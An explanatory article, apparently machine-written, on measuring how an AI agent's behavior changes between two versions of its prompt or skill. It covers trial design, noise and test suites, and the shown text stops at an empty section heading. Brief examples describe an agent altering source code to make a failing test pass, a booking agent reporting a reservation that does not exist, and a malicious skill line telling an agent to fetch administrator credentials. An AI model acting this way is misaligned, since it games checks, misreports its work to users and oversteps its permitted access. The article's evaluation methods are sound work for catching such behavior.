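# Comparing two versions of an agent prompt or skill by their behavior

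## What is a behavioral diff, and why is a text diff not enough?

A behavioral diff describes how an AI agent's behavior differs between two versions of its written instructions. To get one, a developer runs the agent on the same tasks under both versions and compares what it does. A text diff, familiar to programmers from version control, lists the lines or words added and removed. It is quick and exact, and it often shows a reviewer most of what they need to know about a change to ordinary program code. It shows much less about a change to an agent's instructions, because their effect depends on how a model interprets them, and people are not very good at predicting that from the text.

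An agent is a language model together with its *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, manages the text it sees and runs the loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. The *prompt* is the text that the model receives as instructions. A *skill* is a folder of instructions with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and a longer body. The folder can also include scripts and reference files. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from prompt templates, which are fixed pieces of text that a developer inserts into the model's context. A skill also has a condition for when it applies, which is given in the description in SKILL.md. In a behavioral diff, the model and the harness stay fixed and only the prompt or skill changes.

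### How a skill loads

Skills load in stages, which the website for the open Agent Skills standard calls progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context. This takes roughly a hundred tokens (word fragments) per skill, according to *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026). If the agent judges that a task matches a skill's description, it reads the skill's body. The body may point to other files in the skill's folder, which the agent opens or runs only when it needs them.

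Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the October 2025 post that introduced the format, uses a skill for PDF documents as its example. The skill's body mentions forms.md, a file of instructions for filling in forms, which the agent reads only when it has a form to fill in. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts form fields, and the agent can run the script without reading its code.

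The same added line can therefore reach very different numbers of sessions. A line in the description enters every session, including those that have nothing to do with PDFs. A line in the body enters only the sessions in which the agent loads the skill, and a line in forms.md only those that involve a form. A text diff shows which file the line is in but not how often the agent opens that file.

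Destefanis describes a skill as "inert text until a model reads it" and concludes that nobody can test one in isolation the way programmers test a function. Instead, a developer can test the model and the skill together on a task. Bundled scripts are the exception, since they are ordinary code.

### What the comparison estimates

An input *x* is a request together with its files and tools. A *trial* is one complete run of one version of the instructions on *x* from a fresh start. It produces a *trajectory* τ, the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations. Language models usually sample their output at random, so repeated trials give different trajectories. Each version therefore has a probability distribution over trajectories, P_old(τ | x) for the old one and P_new(τ | x) for the new one. A behavioral diff estimates some difference between these distributions over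 a set of inputs.

In practice people mostly pick a feature *f* of the trajectory, some number they can read off it, and estimate the average change over *n* inputs:

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(\tau)\mid x_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f(\tau)\mid x_i]\Big)$$

If *f* is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, Δ is the change in success rate. If *f* counts tokens, Δ is the change in average token count. The choice of *f* matters because Δ can't show a difference that *f* doesn't measure. Differences can also cancel out in the average. For example, an edit that makes the agent much slower on half the inputs and much faster on the rest can leave the average running time unchanged.

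A developer can't observe the two distributions directly and has only a handful of trials from each. One trial per version is a poor basis for comparison. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had made an identical sequence of tool calls. A line-by-line comparison of one old answer with one new answer would therefore show differences almost every time, even if nobody had edited anything. To see how much difference chance alone produces, a developer can run one unchanged version repeatedly and compare the results, which is called a *same-version comparison*.

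Staged loading puts a limit on what some edits can do. Suppose that an edit touches only the body of a skill, and let *q(x)* be the probability that the agent loads the skill on input *x*. Up to the moment of loading, the agent sees the same text under both versions, so *q(x)* is the same for both, and the trials that never load the skill follow the same distribution too. That leaves

$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau\mid x)-P_{\text{old}}(\tau\mid x)=q(x)\,\big[P_{\text{new}}(\tau\mid x,\text{loaded})-P_{\text{old}}(\tau\mid x,\text{loaded})\big]$$

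If the agent loads the skill in 30% of trials, a line that raises the success rate by 20 points in those trials raises the overall rate by only 6 points.

Comparing an agent with and without a skill is a special case of comparing two versions of the skill, where one version is empty. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) makes this comparison using paired trajectories for the same task.

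### An invented example

Here is a made-up case. A team has a skill for writing release notes, the summary of changes that accompanies a new version of a program. Someone adds one line to the body:

```
  # Drafting release notes
+ Run the tests first.
  List the pull requests merged since the last version tag.
  Summarize them for users in CHANGELOG.md.
```

That is the whole text diff. The behavior could differ in several respects:

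| What to compare | Old version | New version, possibly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Release notes | Notes that mention the test results, or no notes at all, only a report that a test fails |
| Actions | Lists the merged changes, writes the summary | Also runs the test command |
| Path | Goes straight from list to draft | Meets a failing test and spends twenty steps debugging before it drafts anything |
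| Cost | A few thousand tokens | Several times that, most of it test output |
| Changed files | CHANGELOG.md | Also a coverage report, or source code that the agent altered to make a test pass |
| Loading | Loads the skill when a user asks for release notes | The same |

The last row follows from the equation above because the new line is in the body, which the agent has not read when it decides whether to load the skill. If the loading rate changed by more than chance would explain, the developer should suspect a fault in the setup. If the author had instead written "runs the tests and drafts release notes" in the description, the agent might load the skill whenever someone wanted the tests run.

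Whoever wrote the line probably had the second row in mind and perhaps the fourth. Only the altered source code would cause trouble, and nothing in the four words suggests that change. Real skills contain many lines that could have unintended effects like this. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that wording about a repository's modules can affect where an agent writes its files, that instructions about dependencies can change the environment it runs in, and that checklists can add cost.

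### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) suggests that the length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. A reviewer with only a text diff will tend to worry about long edits and approve short ones. Ismailov and Asanova took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, altered the problem statements step by step, and ran the models' code against the original tests. When they deleted about 90% of the prompt's words, the code still passed 85% of the time. (One passage of the paper describes each of the ten steps as removing a tenth of the *remaining* words, which would delete about two thirds of the prompt instead.) Much of this resilience came from the function's descriptive name, which survived the deletions. When they replaced it with a neutral placeholder, the median pass rate fell to 65%.

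They also swapped single words that reverse the task, such as "max" for "min". The code should change in response, but it stopped passing the old tests in only 54% of cases. Even that figure may overstate how often the models solved the new problem, since broken code also fails the old tests. Models may also have memorized the standard solutions to well-known LeetCode problems, so the numbers probably don't apply to a company's private skill. Still, a huge deletion did little and a one-word reversal had an effect about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with any rule based on the length of the edit.

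Measuring an edit by meaning instead of length doesn't obviously help. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 single-token rewordings of each of 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot. It compared the distance between two messages' embeddings, the numerical vectors a model takes as input, with how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. On Qwen3-0.6B the rank correlation was 0.21. A distance computed from the model's own derivatives had a correlation of 0.84, so the effect was predictable, but only by using the model itself. The most disruptive swaps involved function words, small grammatical words that a reviewer would hardly notice. The study used two very small models and measured only next-token probabilities, so it is weak evidence of how large such effects are in a modern agent.

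*From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that developers had polished the presentation and wording of 55.9% of the skills they customized. The paper treats these edits as leaving behavior unchanged, but that needs to be tested. Other edits are meant to change behavior, and *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirms that adding a concrete rule makes models follow it more often. A few edits are dangerous. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) gives the example of a skill file that instructs an agent to retrieve administrator credentials. That instruction could be a single line among routine updates.

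### How sensitive are models to wording?

Even changes to a prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy. In the well-known paper *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording fixed, varying only capitalization, the spacing between fields, and the separator after a word like "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Neither larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, nor instruction tuning eliminated the sensitivity.

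Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to multiple-choice options, and another extracts the answer with a fixed pattern. Both can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in an unexpected form, and a new template changes the form. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks under 12 paraphrased templates. They scored the results with these conventional methods and with a *judge model*, a language model that compares each response with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. On the MATH benchmark, where the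 rule-based scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results, which suggests that the problem is rigid scoring rather than the use of rules.

This is a strong reply on average accuracy. The models were mostly newer and the templates were different, so it doesn't repeat the 2023 experiment, but the Gemma-2 results show that scoring alone can create a very large apparent effect.

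The results for individual questions are less reassuring. Human annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but someone reviewing an edit might look at the other 27%, where at least one rewording changed whether the answer was judged correct. On GPQA-Diamond, the least stable of the six benchmarks, that share was 48%. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Any two templates would disagree on fewer questions than all 12 do, though, so a single edit should change fewer verdicts than these figures suggest.

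Judge models are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges with a pair of equivalent grading prompts. One judge's majority preference stayed the same on only 8 of 10 questions, and the other's on only 7. The sample is tiny, and these judges had to choose the better of two responses, which is harder than checking a response against a known answer, the task in Hua and colleagues' study.

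More recent work still finds variation when a judge scores the answers. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had the model Qwen-plus answer them all, and had a judge score the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied within each group of variants, but less in groups with a high average (R² = 0.70), perhaps partly because scores near 100 have little room to spread. Some variants went well beyond rephrasing, with typos, irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness. The model also answered each prompt only once, so the spread includes ordinary run-to-run variation. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models remain sensitive in other ways, for instance to the requested output format or the available tools.

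So an edit that preserves meaning probably changes a capable model's average score far less than you would expect from the 2023 numbers, but still flips the outcome on some individual tasks. Most of this evidence comes from single answers by models from 2025 or earlier. A small early difference has more chances to grow in an agent that takes dozens of steps.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers have long used behavioral, or black-box, testing, which checks a program's outputs for given inputs and ignores its internals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this to language models with a method called CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. For example, a sentiment classifier should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not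 matter, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a message to an airline. A directional test makes a change with an expected effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message should not make the classifier rate it as more positive. One commercial classifier failed 20.8% of the location swaps and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

Invariance and directional tests check whether two outputs have an expected relation, so they don't need a correct answer. A behavioral diff has the same structure, but it keeps the input fixed and changes the instructions.

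A second line of work began with updates to image classifiers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the old model gets case *i* right and 0 if it does not, and let *bᵢ* record the same for the new model. The negative flip rate over *N* cases is then

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\sum_{i} a_i\,(1-b_i)}{N}$$

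Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those images went from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, replacing one copy with the other would break about 5% of all cases without changing the overall accuracy.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, extended the concern to language models used through an online service, where the provider may silently update the model while the prompt stays the same. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, cite that project's finding on toxic comment detection that some previously correct predictions became wrong in 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy. Mitra and Mahmud themselves keep the model fixed, edit the prompt, and count the tasks that each edit fixes or breaks.

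## How are two versions run so that only the edit differs?

Both versions have to run with the same model, harness, tools, settings and starting files, and each runs several times on every input. If the agent's behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the edit is the only remaining explanation. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* keeps the task, container, data files, grading script, harness and model the same within each pair and changes only the skill setup. Keeping everything else the same is hard in practice because agents pick up text and settings from places the developer may have forgotten about, and hosted models and harnesses can change during a test.

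### What has to stay fixed

The runs should use a dated model snapshot if the provider offers one. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often coding agents load skills, used an OpenAI model with no dated snapshot, so the model behind the name could have changed during the study. Its protocol requires repeating all the trials for a configuration if the model or harness version is found to have changed.

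The harness, meaning the software around the model, also has to stay the same for both versions. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt. The API that developers use to call the model directly had not changed. If someone had tested the old version of a skill in Claude Code on March 1 and the new version on March 10, the model's name would have been the same, but the default reasoning effort dropped on March 4, so the comparison would have mixed the effect of the edit with the effect of the harness change.

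*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has no results yet, but it gives a useful checklist of what else to keep the same for both versions, including sampling settings, tool versions, task order, and limits on time, tokens and rounds of action. If an edit adds steps, a tight limit can cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded slowly.

Every trial also needs a fresh starting state, or a later trial may read notes and files that an earlier one left behind. Dong and colleagues give each run a new workspace, session and memory store, and let only the API credentials carry over. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, run `git clean -fdx` in the workspace before each trial. That command deletes untracked files, but undoing an agent's changes to tracked files takes a separate reset. A conversation can also carry material from one test to the next, so the test tool that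 Anthropic describes in *Improving skill-creator* gives each run its own agent with an empty context.

### A small example

Promptfoo's *Test Agent Skills*, a guide to the company's testing tool, compares two versions of a code-review skill. Each version sits in its own folder, next to an identical source file:

```
fixtures/
├── v1/
│   ├── .claude/skills/review-standards/SKILL.md   <- old version
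│   └── src/auth.ts
└── v2/
    ├── .claude/skills/review-standards/SKILL.md   <- new version
    └── src/auth.ts
```

The configuration file defines two agents with the same model, permissions and output format. They differ only in their working folder. One task is to review password handling and token comparison in `auth.ts`, and the other covers only password handling. For each trial, the tool checks whether the agent loaded the skill and what share of the expected problems it reported. The option `--repeat 3` runs everything three times, and `--no-cache` ensures fresh runs.

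This is a good template, but its scoring has two weaknesses. The password-only task should catch a version that ignores the requested scope, but the scoring code counts only the expected problems that the agent found, so a review that also flags token comparison still gets full marks. The code also looks for exact labels such as `weak-password-hash`, which neither the request nor the output format mentions. If only the new version of the skill listed those labels, it would score higher because the agent used the expected wording.

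Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a similar problem when they audited SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs agents on the same tasks with and without skills. One task asks for a distance related to an earthquake, and its grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value. Three reasonable methods identify the same earthquake but give distances of 3,553, 4,153 and 3,878 km, and only the last passes. The skill specifies the map projection that produces this answer, but the task prompt doesn't. Average scores on the task rose from 3.8% without the skill to 71.2% with it. They found three tasks with gaps of this kind, which made up 4% of the paired results but 17% of the total gain from skills. The remedy is to put every rule the grader enforces into the task prompt, so that both versions get it.

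### Repeats and same-version comparisons

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran unchanged coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst of the ten success rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Even at temperature 0, where the model should in theory always choose its most probable next token, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change the output. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions. A developer who runs each version once could easily see a three-point improvement from an edit that has no effect.

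Single runs are still common. NVIDIA reports that 85% of its skills with published results had one attempt per task, and the rest had two. Averages over a large catalog can still be reliable with so few runs, but the result for one skill may not be. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports one case where an estimated effect changed from +23.3 points to −9.3 between repetitions that were supposed to be identical.

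A same-version comparison measures this noise directly. The developer runs the old version twice as many times as the comparison needs, splits the trials at random into two groups, and compares the groups as if they came from different versions. This works for any measure, such as success rate, token count or the number of files changed. If the two groups typically differ by four points, a four-point difference between the old and new versions is not evidence that the edit had an effect. Repeated runs of the new version are useful too, because an edit can make an agent more erratic without changing its average.

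Repeating every setting can be expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated all eight of its baseline settings and nine of its 24 treated ones, but ran the other 15 only once, because running every setting three times would have cost about $7,500. That's a reasonable way to save money if the noise is similar across settings.

Zhang and Long use existing trials as a substitute for a same-version comparison. For each task and agent, they shuffle the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the trials, which removes any real effect, and then repeat the analysis. With at most three trials per condition, shuffled data produced an apparent loss in about 368 of 1,531 cases, more than the 206 in the real data. The shuffled figure is somewhat inflated, because mixing the trials of a very helpful skill creates apparent losses half the time.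 They also tested a rule that skips the skill whenever the agent already does well without it. When they replayed the rule on the recorded trials, it appeared to gain 2.7 points, but it also appeared to gain 3.5 points on shuffled data, where no real gain was possible. The section on task success covers how many trials a given effect needs.

### Order, failures and logs

If all the old trials run on Monday and all the new ones on Thursday, anything that changed in between will look like an effect of the edit. Using the same tasks for both versions doesn't prevent this, as *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out, but interleaving the trials mostly does. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026) alternates which condition goes first from one block of tasks to the next, then reverses the order in the second round. Reusing last month's runs of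 the old version saves money but carries the same risk. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reused earlier runs for some of its no-skill results, and acknowledges that it can't rule out drift in the hosted model.

Both versions need the same rule for failed runs. A sensible rule is to rerun a trial if a network fault or a crashed server interrupted it, and to count it as a failure if the agent ran out of time. In one part of the data that Zhang and Long examined, agents ran out of time in 23.6% of trials with a skill and 24.1% without, so the skill made no visible difference. When they dropped the timeouts that had no score, the apparent rates became 9.0% with a skill and 7.1% without, which made skills seem to cause timeouts.

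For each trial, *Skill Roulette* logs hashes of the repository and the prompt, confirmation of the reset, the model and harness versions, and the provider that served each request. Dong and colleagues also record which skills the harness offered and which the agent loaded. A developer should also keep the exact text that the model received at the start. A text diff between a trial of the old version and one of the new should then show only the edit, and it takes seconds to run.

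### Baselines that contain the skill

That diff would expose a baseline that already includes what it is supposed to lack. SkillsBench's maintainers extracted the opening prompts of six "no-skill" trials in a harness called OpenHands. According to Zhang and Long, four of those prompts listed 48 skills that come with the harness. A separate audit of 2,333 trials flagged 58 for abnormal skill loading or for a skill leaking into a no-skill run. When comparing two versions of one skill, the equivalent mistake is leaving a copy in a personal or shared folder that the harness also searches. Both conditions may then load that same copy, and the edit appears to have no effect.

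Deleting the skill is a safer way to create a baseline than telling the agent to ignore it. *SkillEvolver* (2026) deletes the skill before its exploration runs. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) leaves the skill installed and instructs the agent not to open, invoke or rely on it. That instruction may itself change the agent's behavior, and the agent may still see the skill's description. The task's wording can also interfere with the condition that has the skill. Two tasks in the plugin-migration study described the exercise as closed-book even though one condition had a skill to consult.

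### Control edits

A clean comparison shows that two texts have different effects, but not which part of the edit is responsible. A longer skill might distract the model regardless of its content. To separate such explanations, researchers write *control edits*, extra versions that include one part of the change and leave out the rest.

Yang and Fan tested web-development skills against irrelevant skills of nearly the same length. With Claude Sonnet 4, a relevant skill lowered the success rate by 4.2 points and an irrelevant one by 3.3, so most of the harm seems to come from the long extra block of text in the prompt. With GPT-5.1, a relevant skill lowered it by 1.3 points and an irrelevant one by only 0.2, which suggests that the content did the harm, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Without the irrelevant skills for comparison, someone might have tried to shorten the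 text for both models. *SkillCenter* (2026) uses irrelevant "placebo" skills in the same way and reports that skills retrieved by keyword never beat them.

Another control is to remove lines from the prompt one at a time. The system-prompt line behind some of the Claude Code complaints was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and it had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines one at a time, and one of the tests showed a 3% drop.

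### What real revisions do to agents

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang and colleagues apply most of this procedure to edits that people actually made. They reconstructed the histories of 3,159 revised skills from public repositories and got 2,608 pairs in which the first and last versions differ. In 55% of these pairs, the revision changed a rule or procedure.

From these pairs they selected added lines that give an instruction and name a concrete command, path or identifier. For each, a language model wrote a realistic request that needs the instruction but doesn't mention it, along with the strings that a compliant answer must or must not contain. This produced 396 test requests, which they call probes. In one example, the new version of a skill for organizing notes adds an instruction to read `knowledge/projects/_index.md`, and the probe is a request to file a note about marketing strategy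 in the right project folder. An answer passes if it names that path.

Each model answered each probe under three conditions. Under *none*, it saw only the skill's name and description. Under *old*, it also saw the body of the old version, and under *new*, it saw the body of the new version instead. On the note-filing probe, 16 models gave 80 answers per condition. No answers passed under *none* or *old*, and 43 passed under *new*.

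Across those 16 open-weight models, the new version raised the pass rate by 0.41 on average, from roughly a quarter of answers to two thirds. Every model improved, as did five closed models that answered a subset of the probes. Models gained between 0.51 and 0.66 when the old version didn't mention the command or path, but 0.08 on average when it did, partly because they often complied already and partly because many of these "new" rules restated old ones.

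A first and last version can differ in many lines, so Wang and colleagues also ran four control edits on four small models:

| Control edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Old version plus only the rule line | About two thirds of the full gain |
| New version without the rule line | Compliance 0.21 lower than with it |
| Old version plus unrelated text, as long as the revision's growth | No detectable effect |
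| Old version plus a sentence that names the command or path but states no rule | Compliance 0.15 lower than with the rule line |

Most of the gain clearly comes from the rule line. The last control matters because a model can pass the check by repeating a string it has just seen. By subtraction, mentioning the string without a rule probably accounts for about 0.1 of the gain. The null result for unrelated text doesn't contradict Yang and Fan, who added an entire skill and measured task success. The unrelated-text control added only as much text as the revision did and measured compliance with one rule.

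Revisions that changed only prose or examples hardly affected compliance with the rules they left alone. The average change was +0.017, well inside the 0.08 margin the researchers had set in advance. This gives some support to the assumption in *From Registry to Repository* that polishing a skill leaves behavior unchanged, but only for existing rules that probes like these can check. A rewrite could still alter the agent's tone or the order of its steps, and these probes wouldn't detect it.

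Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33. Grouped by the hand-checked reason for deletion, the drop was 0.12 for duplicate lines and 0.58 for rules that another rule had replaced. Adding a rule also raised the rate at which models used its command or path by 0.02 to 0.06 on 260 requests that didn't need it. That is small next to the intended effect, but most requests may not need the rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 25% of later commits in a skill's area need a given new rule, with a wide interval of 14% to 40%. On that estimate, the average gain across requests in that area is closer to 0.10 than 0.41.

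The effect also shrinks in settings more like an agent's. The researchers placed probes in contexts of about 15,000 and 40,000 tokens, with tool definitions and earlier exploration of the repository. About three fifths of the gain remained at the shorter length and two fifths at the longer.

### From single answers to agents

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues built 80 tasks in which an agent works in a sandboxed copy of the repository for up to twelve steps. They removed the skill from the copy, so the agent saw only the version under test. The grader checked whether the agent took the required action, such as running the command or reading the file, and ignored its written answer.

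| Model | Required action, old → new | Gain with the body in the prompt | Gain when the agent decides whether to load it | Change in human-judged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 0.42 → 0.62 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Devstral Small | 0.44 → 0.80 | +0.36 | +0.13 | not judged |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 → 0.81 | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

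The repository copies matched the new version of each skill, so an old version could fail just because it named files that no longer existed. The average gain was +0.22 on the 62 tasks where everything the old version named was still there, and +0.23 on all 80, so stale references don't explain much of the gain.

The last column comes from human annotators who judged the finished work without knowing which model or version produced it. For the three agents they judged, correctness rose by 0.10 on average, while the rate of required actions rose by about 0.18. For Sonnet 4.5 alone, the interval runs from −0.06 to +0.18, which is compatible with no improvement.

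Following a rule is different from getting the task right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that announces a reservation when the database contains none. A string check on the announcement would pass. The check on single answers in *Agent Skill Evolution* measures rule-following fairly well. When it passed an answer, human annotators nearly always agreed that the answer followed the rule. It missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers that did, and it missed more of them under the new version, so the gain in rule-following is larger when calculated from the annotators' labels, about 0.52. But an agent can read the right index file, as a rule requires, and then put the note in the wrong folder. It can also complete the task well in a way that the rule's author didn't think of.

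These results apply to rules that a program can check by looking for a string. The filter kept only 17% of the candidate lines, and it tended to drop prohibitions and conditional rules. A prohibition such as "never push to the main branch" may work quite differently from an instruction such as "run this command". The models answered without extended reasoning, and they are weaker than the best agents of late 2026. The size of the gains probably won't carry over to those agents, but the design should.

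The difference in token use depends on what a developer compares. In single answers, the new version added 18% to 19% more input tokens and made the output slightly shorter. Over a whole sandbox episode, the researchers detected no increase in token use, because the agent took fewer steps with the longer skill. Including the old version's body in the prompt, rather than only its name and description, raised token use by 37% to 57%. For about one in five combinations of rule and model, the new rule made the prompt longer with no detectable gain in compliance. Of the 55 rules for which this was true of at least half the models, 27 described things the models already did, and the models didn't comply with the other 28 whether or not the prompt included them.

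### Forced and on-demand loading

In a *forced-loading* test, the harness puts the skill's body into the prompt every time, while in an *on-demand* test, the agent decides whether to load it, as in normal use. When Wang and colleagues switched from forced to on-demand loading, the average gain in required actions fell from 0.23 to 0.12, so about half of the gain remained (interval 28% to 75%).

Multiplying the forced result by the loading rate doesn't reliably predict the on-demand result. The formula in the previous section does multiply by that rate, but it uses a difference measured in trials where the agent chose to load the skill. A forced test also includes inputs on which the agent would never have loaded it, and it puts the skill's text in a different place in the context.

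In the sandbox data, the shortcut gave only rough predictions. Qwen 3.5-27B opened the skill in 89% of episodes with the new version. The sandbox displayed only the beginning and end of long files, so only 71% of those reads showed the new rule, which therefore reached the model in about 63% of episodes. Scaling the forced gain of 0.20 by that share predicts a gain of 0.13, and the measured gain was 0.08. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation predicts about 0.12, and the measured gain was 0.19. The samples are too small to draw firm conclusions from either gap. Once the rule was on screen, Sonnet acted on it in 88% of episodes and Qwen in 61%.

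A forced test is better for checking whether the new wording works when the agent reads it, and it doesn't waste trials on runs that never load the skill. An on-demand test estimates what users will get. If an edit helps in the forced test but not in the on-demand test, the developer should check the description or how the harness displays the file before rewriting the rule. If the edit has no effect in either test, the rule itself is more likely to be the problem.

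An on-demand test also depends on what else is installed. Promptfoo's example lets the agent decide whether to load the skill but makes only that skill available, so the agent never has to choose between skills. *SkillBuffBench* plans separate conditions for no skill, a skill that a person has picked for the task, and a whole library from which the agent must choose. A developer whose users have dozens of skills installed should test with a similar library and keep it identical for both versions.

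## Which inputs should both versions be run on?

An input suite should include both ordinary requests and inputs that the developer picks because the edit might matter there. A random sample of ordinary requests can estimate Δ, the average change introduced in the first section, but it may contain few cases that the edit affects. The picked inputs reveal the edit's effects in far fewer trials, but their average is a poor guide to what users will experience, because the developer chose the mix.

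### Sources of inputs

Logged requests are the best evidence of what users ask for, including vague wording and missing files that a developer wouldn't think to invent. But they include few rare or dangerous requests, and a new agent has no logs. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners about how they choose test inputs. Some sorted inputs into easy, medium and hard. Others added requests outside the product's scope, because real users try anything, or sensitive ones that might lead a chatbot to mention a client's competitors. One described a session of an hour or two in which three developers tried about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the results looked good. A checklist would make this less haphazard, and *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six kinds of risk to test for: factual errors,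 harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security leaks, bias, instability after updates, and deliberate misuse.

Past failures are easy to collect and involve problems that somebody cared about. But the old version may pass a task on a second attempt after failing it once. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) took tasks that agents had failed, had a model rewrite the skills to emphasize the instructions the agents had ignored, and ran the tasks again. On average, 16% of the reruns succeeded. The study doesn't report rerunning those tasks with the original skills, so some of the reruns probably succeeded by chance. A developer who uses past failures should run the old version on them again rather than rely on the recorded result.

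Some inputs should test the edited line directly. If the edit adds a rule, this can be a request where the rule applies but isn't mentioned, like the probes Wang and colleagues wrote. Deleted prohibitions are harder to test. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) planted faults in agent systems and measured how often test suites detected them. When the fault was a removed restriction, ordinary suites had detection scores of only 0.19 to 0.28, because an agent that is now allowed to use a tool does so only occasionally. A suite that deliberately probed the restriction scored 1.0. So if an edit lifts an airline agent's ban on changing seats, the suite should include a customer who wants a different seat.

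Both versions should also be run on inputs where the edit shouldn't change the agent's behavior, similar to the invariance tests in CheckList. For an edit to a skill's body, requests that never load the skill only check the setup. Requests that load the skill but don't need the new line are more informative because they show whether the agent applies the line too widely.

Finally, a colleague should set aside some inputs that the editor never sees. An editor who knows all the inputs may fix only those cases (see the section on task success).

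### A suite for the release-notes edit

The invented edit from the first section added "Run the tests first." to the body of a skill for drafting release notes. Here is a suite of 12 inputs for it:

| | Input | Source | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write the release notes for 2.4"; all tests pass | Log | Whether the agent runs the tests once and then writes the notes |
| 2 | The same request for a release with 60 pull requests | Log | Whether long test output leads the agent to leave out changes |
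| 3 | A release with a reverted change that the agent once listed as new | Past failure | Whether the old mistake persists |
| 4 | A release with one failing test | Written for the edit | Whether the agent reports the failure, stops, or starts altering source code |
| 5 | A repository without tests | Written for the edit | Whether the agent moves on or starts writing tests |
| 6 | Tests that take longer than the time limit | Written for the edit | Whether the agent ever gets to the notes |
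| 7 | "Draft the notes, but don't run anything" | Written for the edit | Whether the agent follows the user or the skill |
| 8 | "Fix the spelling mistake in last month's release notes" | Should not change | Whether the agent runs tests for no reason |
| 9 | "Run the tests and tell me what fails" | Should not change | Whether the agent still does only this |
| 10 | "Explain what this function does" | Should not change | Any difference, which would suggest a fault in the setup |
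| 11 | A request from another team's log | Held out | Whether the results on inputs 1 and 2 hold up |
| 12 | A request about a repository in another programming language | Held out | The same, with an unfamiliar test command |

With five trials per version on each input, this takes 120 runs. The developer should read the results row by row, since an average over this mix of inputs would mean very little. The altered source code from the first section would most likely turn up on input 4. Four or five ordinary requests are too few to estimate the effect on typical use, so a team that wants that estimate needs a larger sample from its logs.

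### Generating inputs from a prompt

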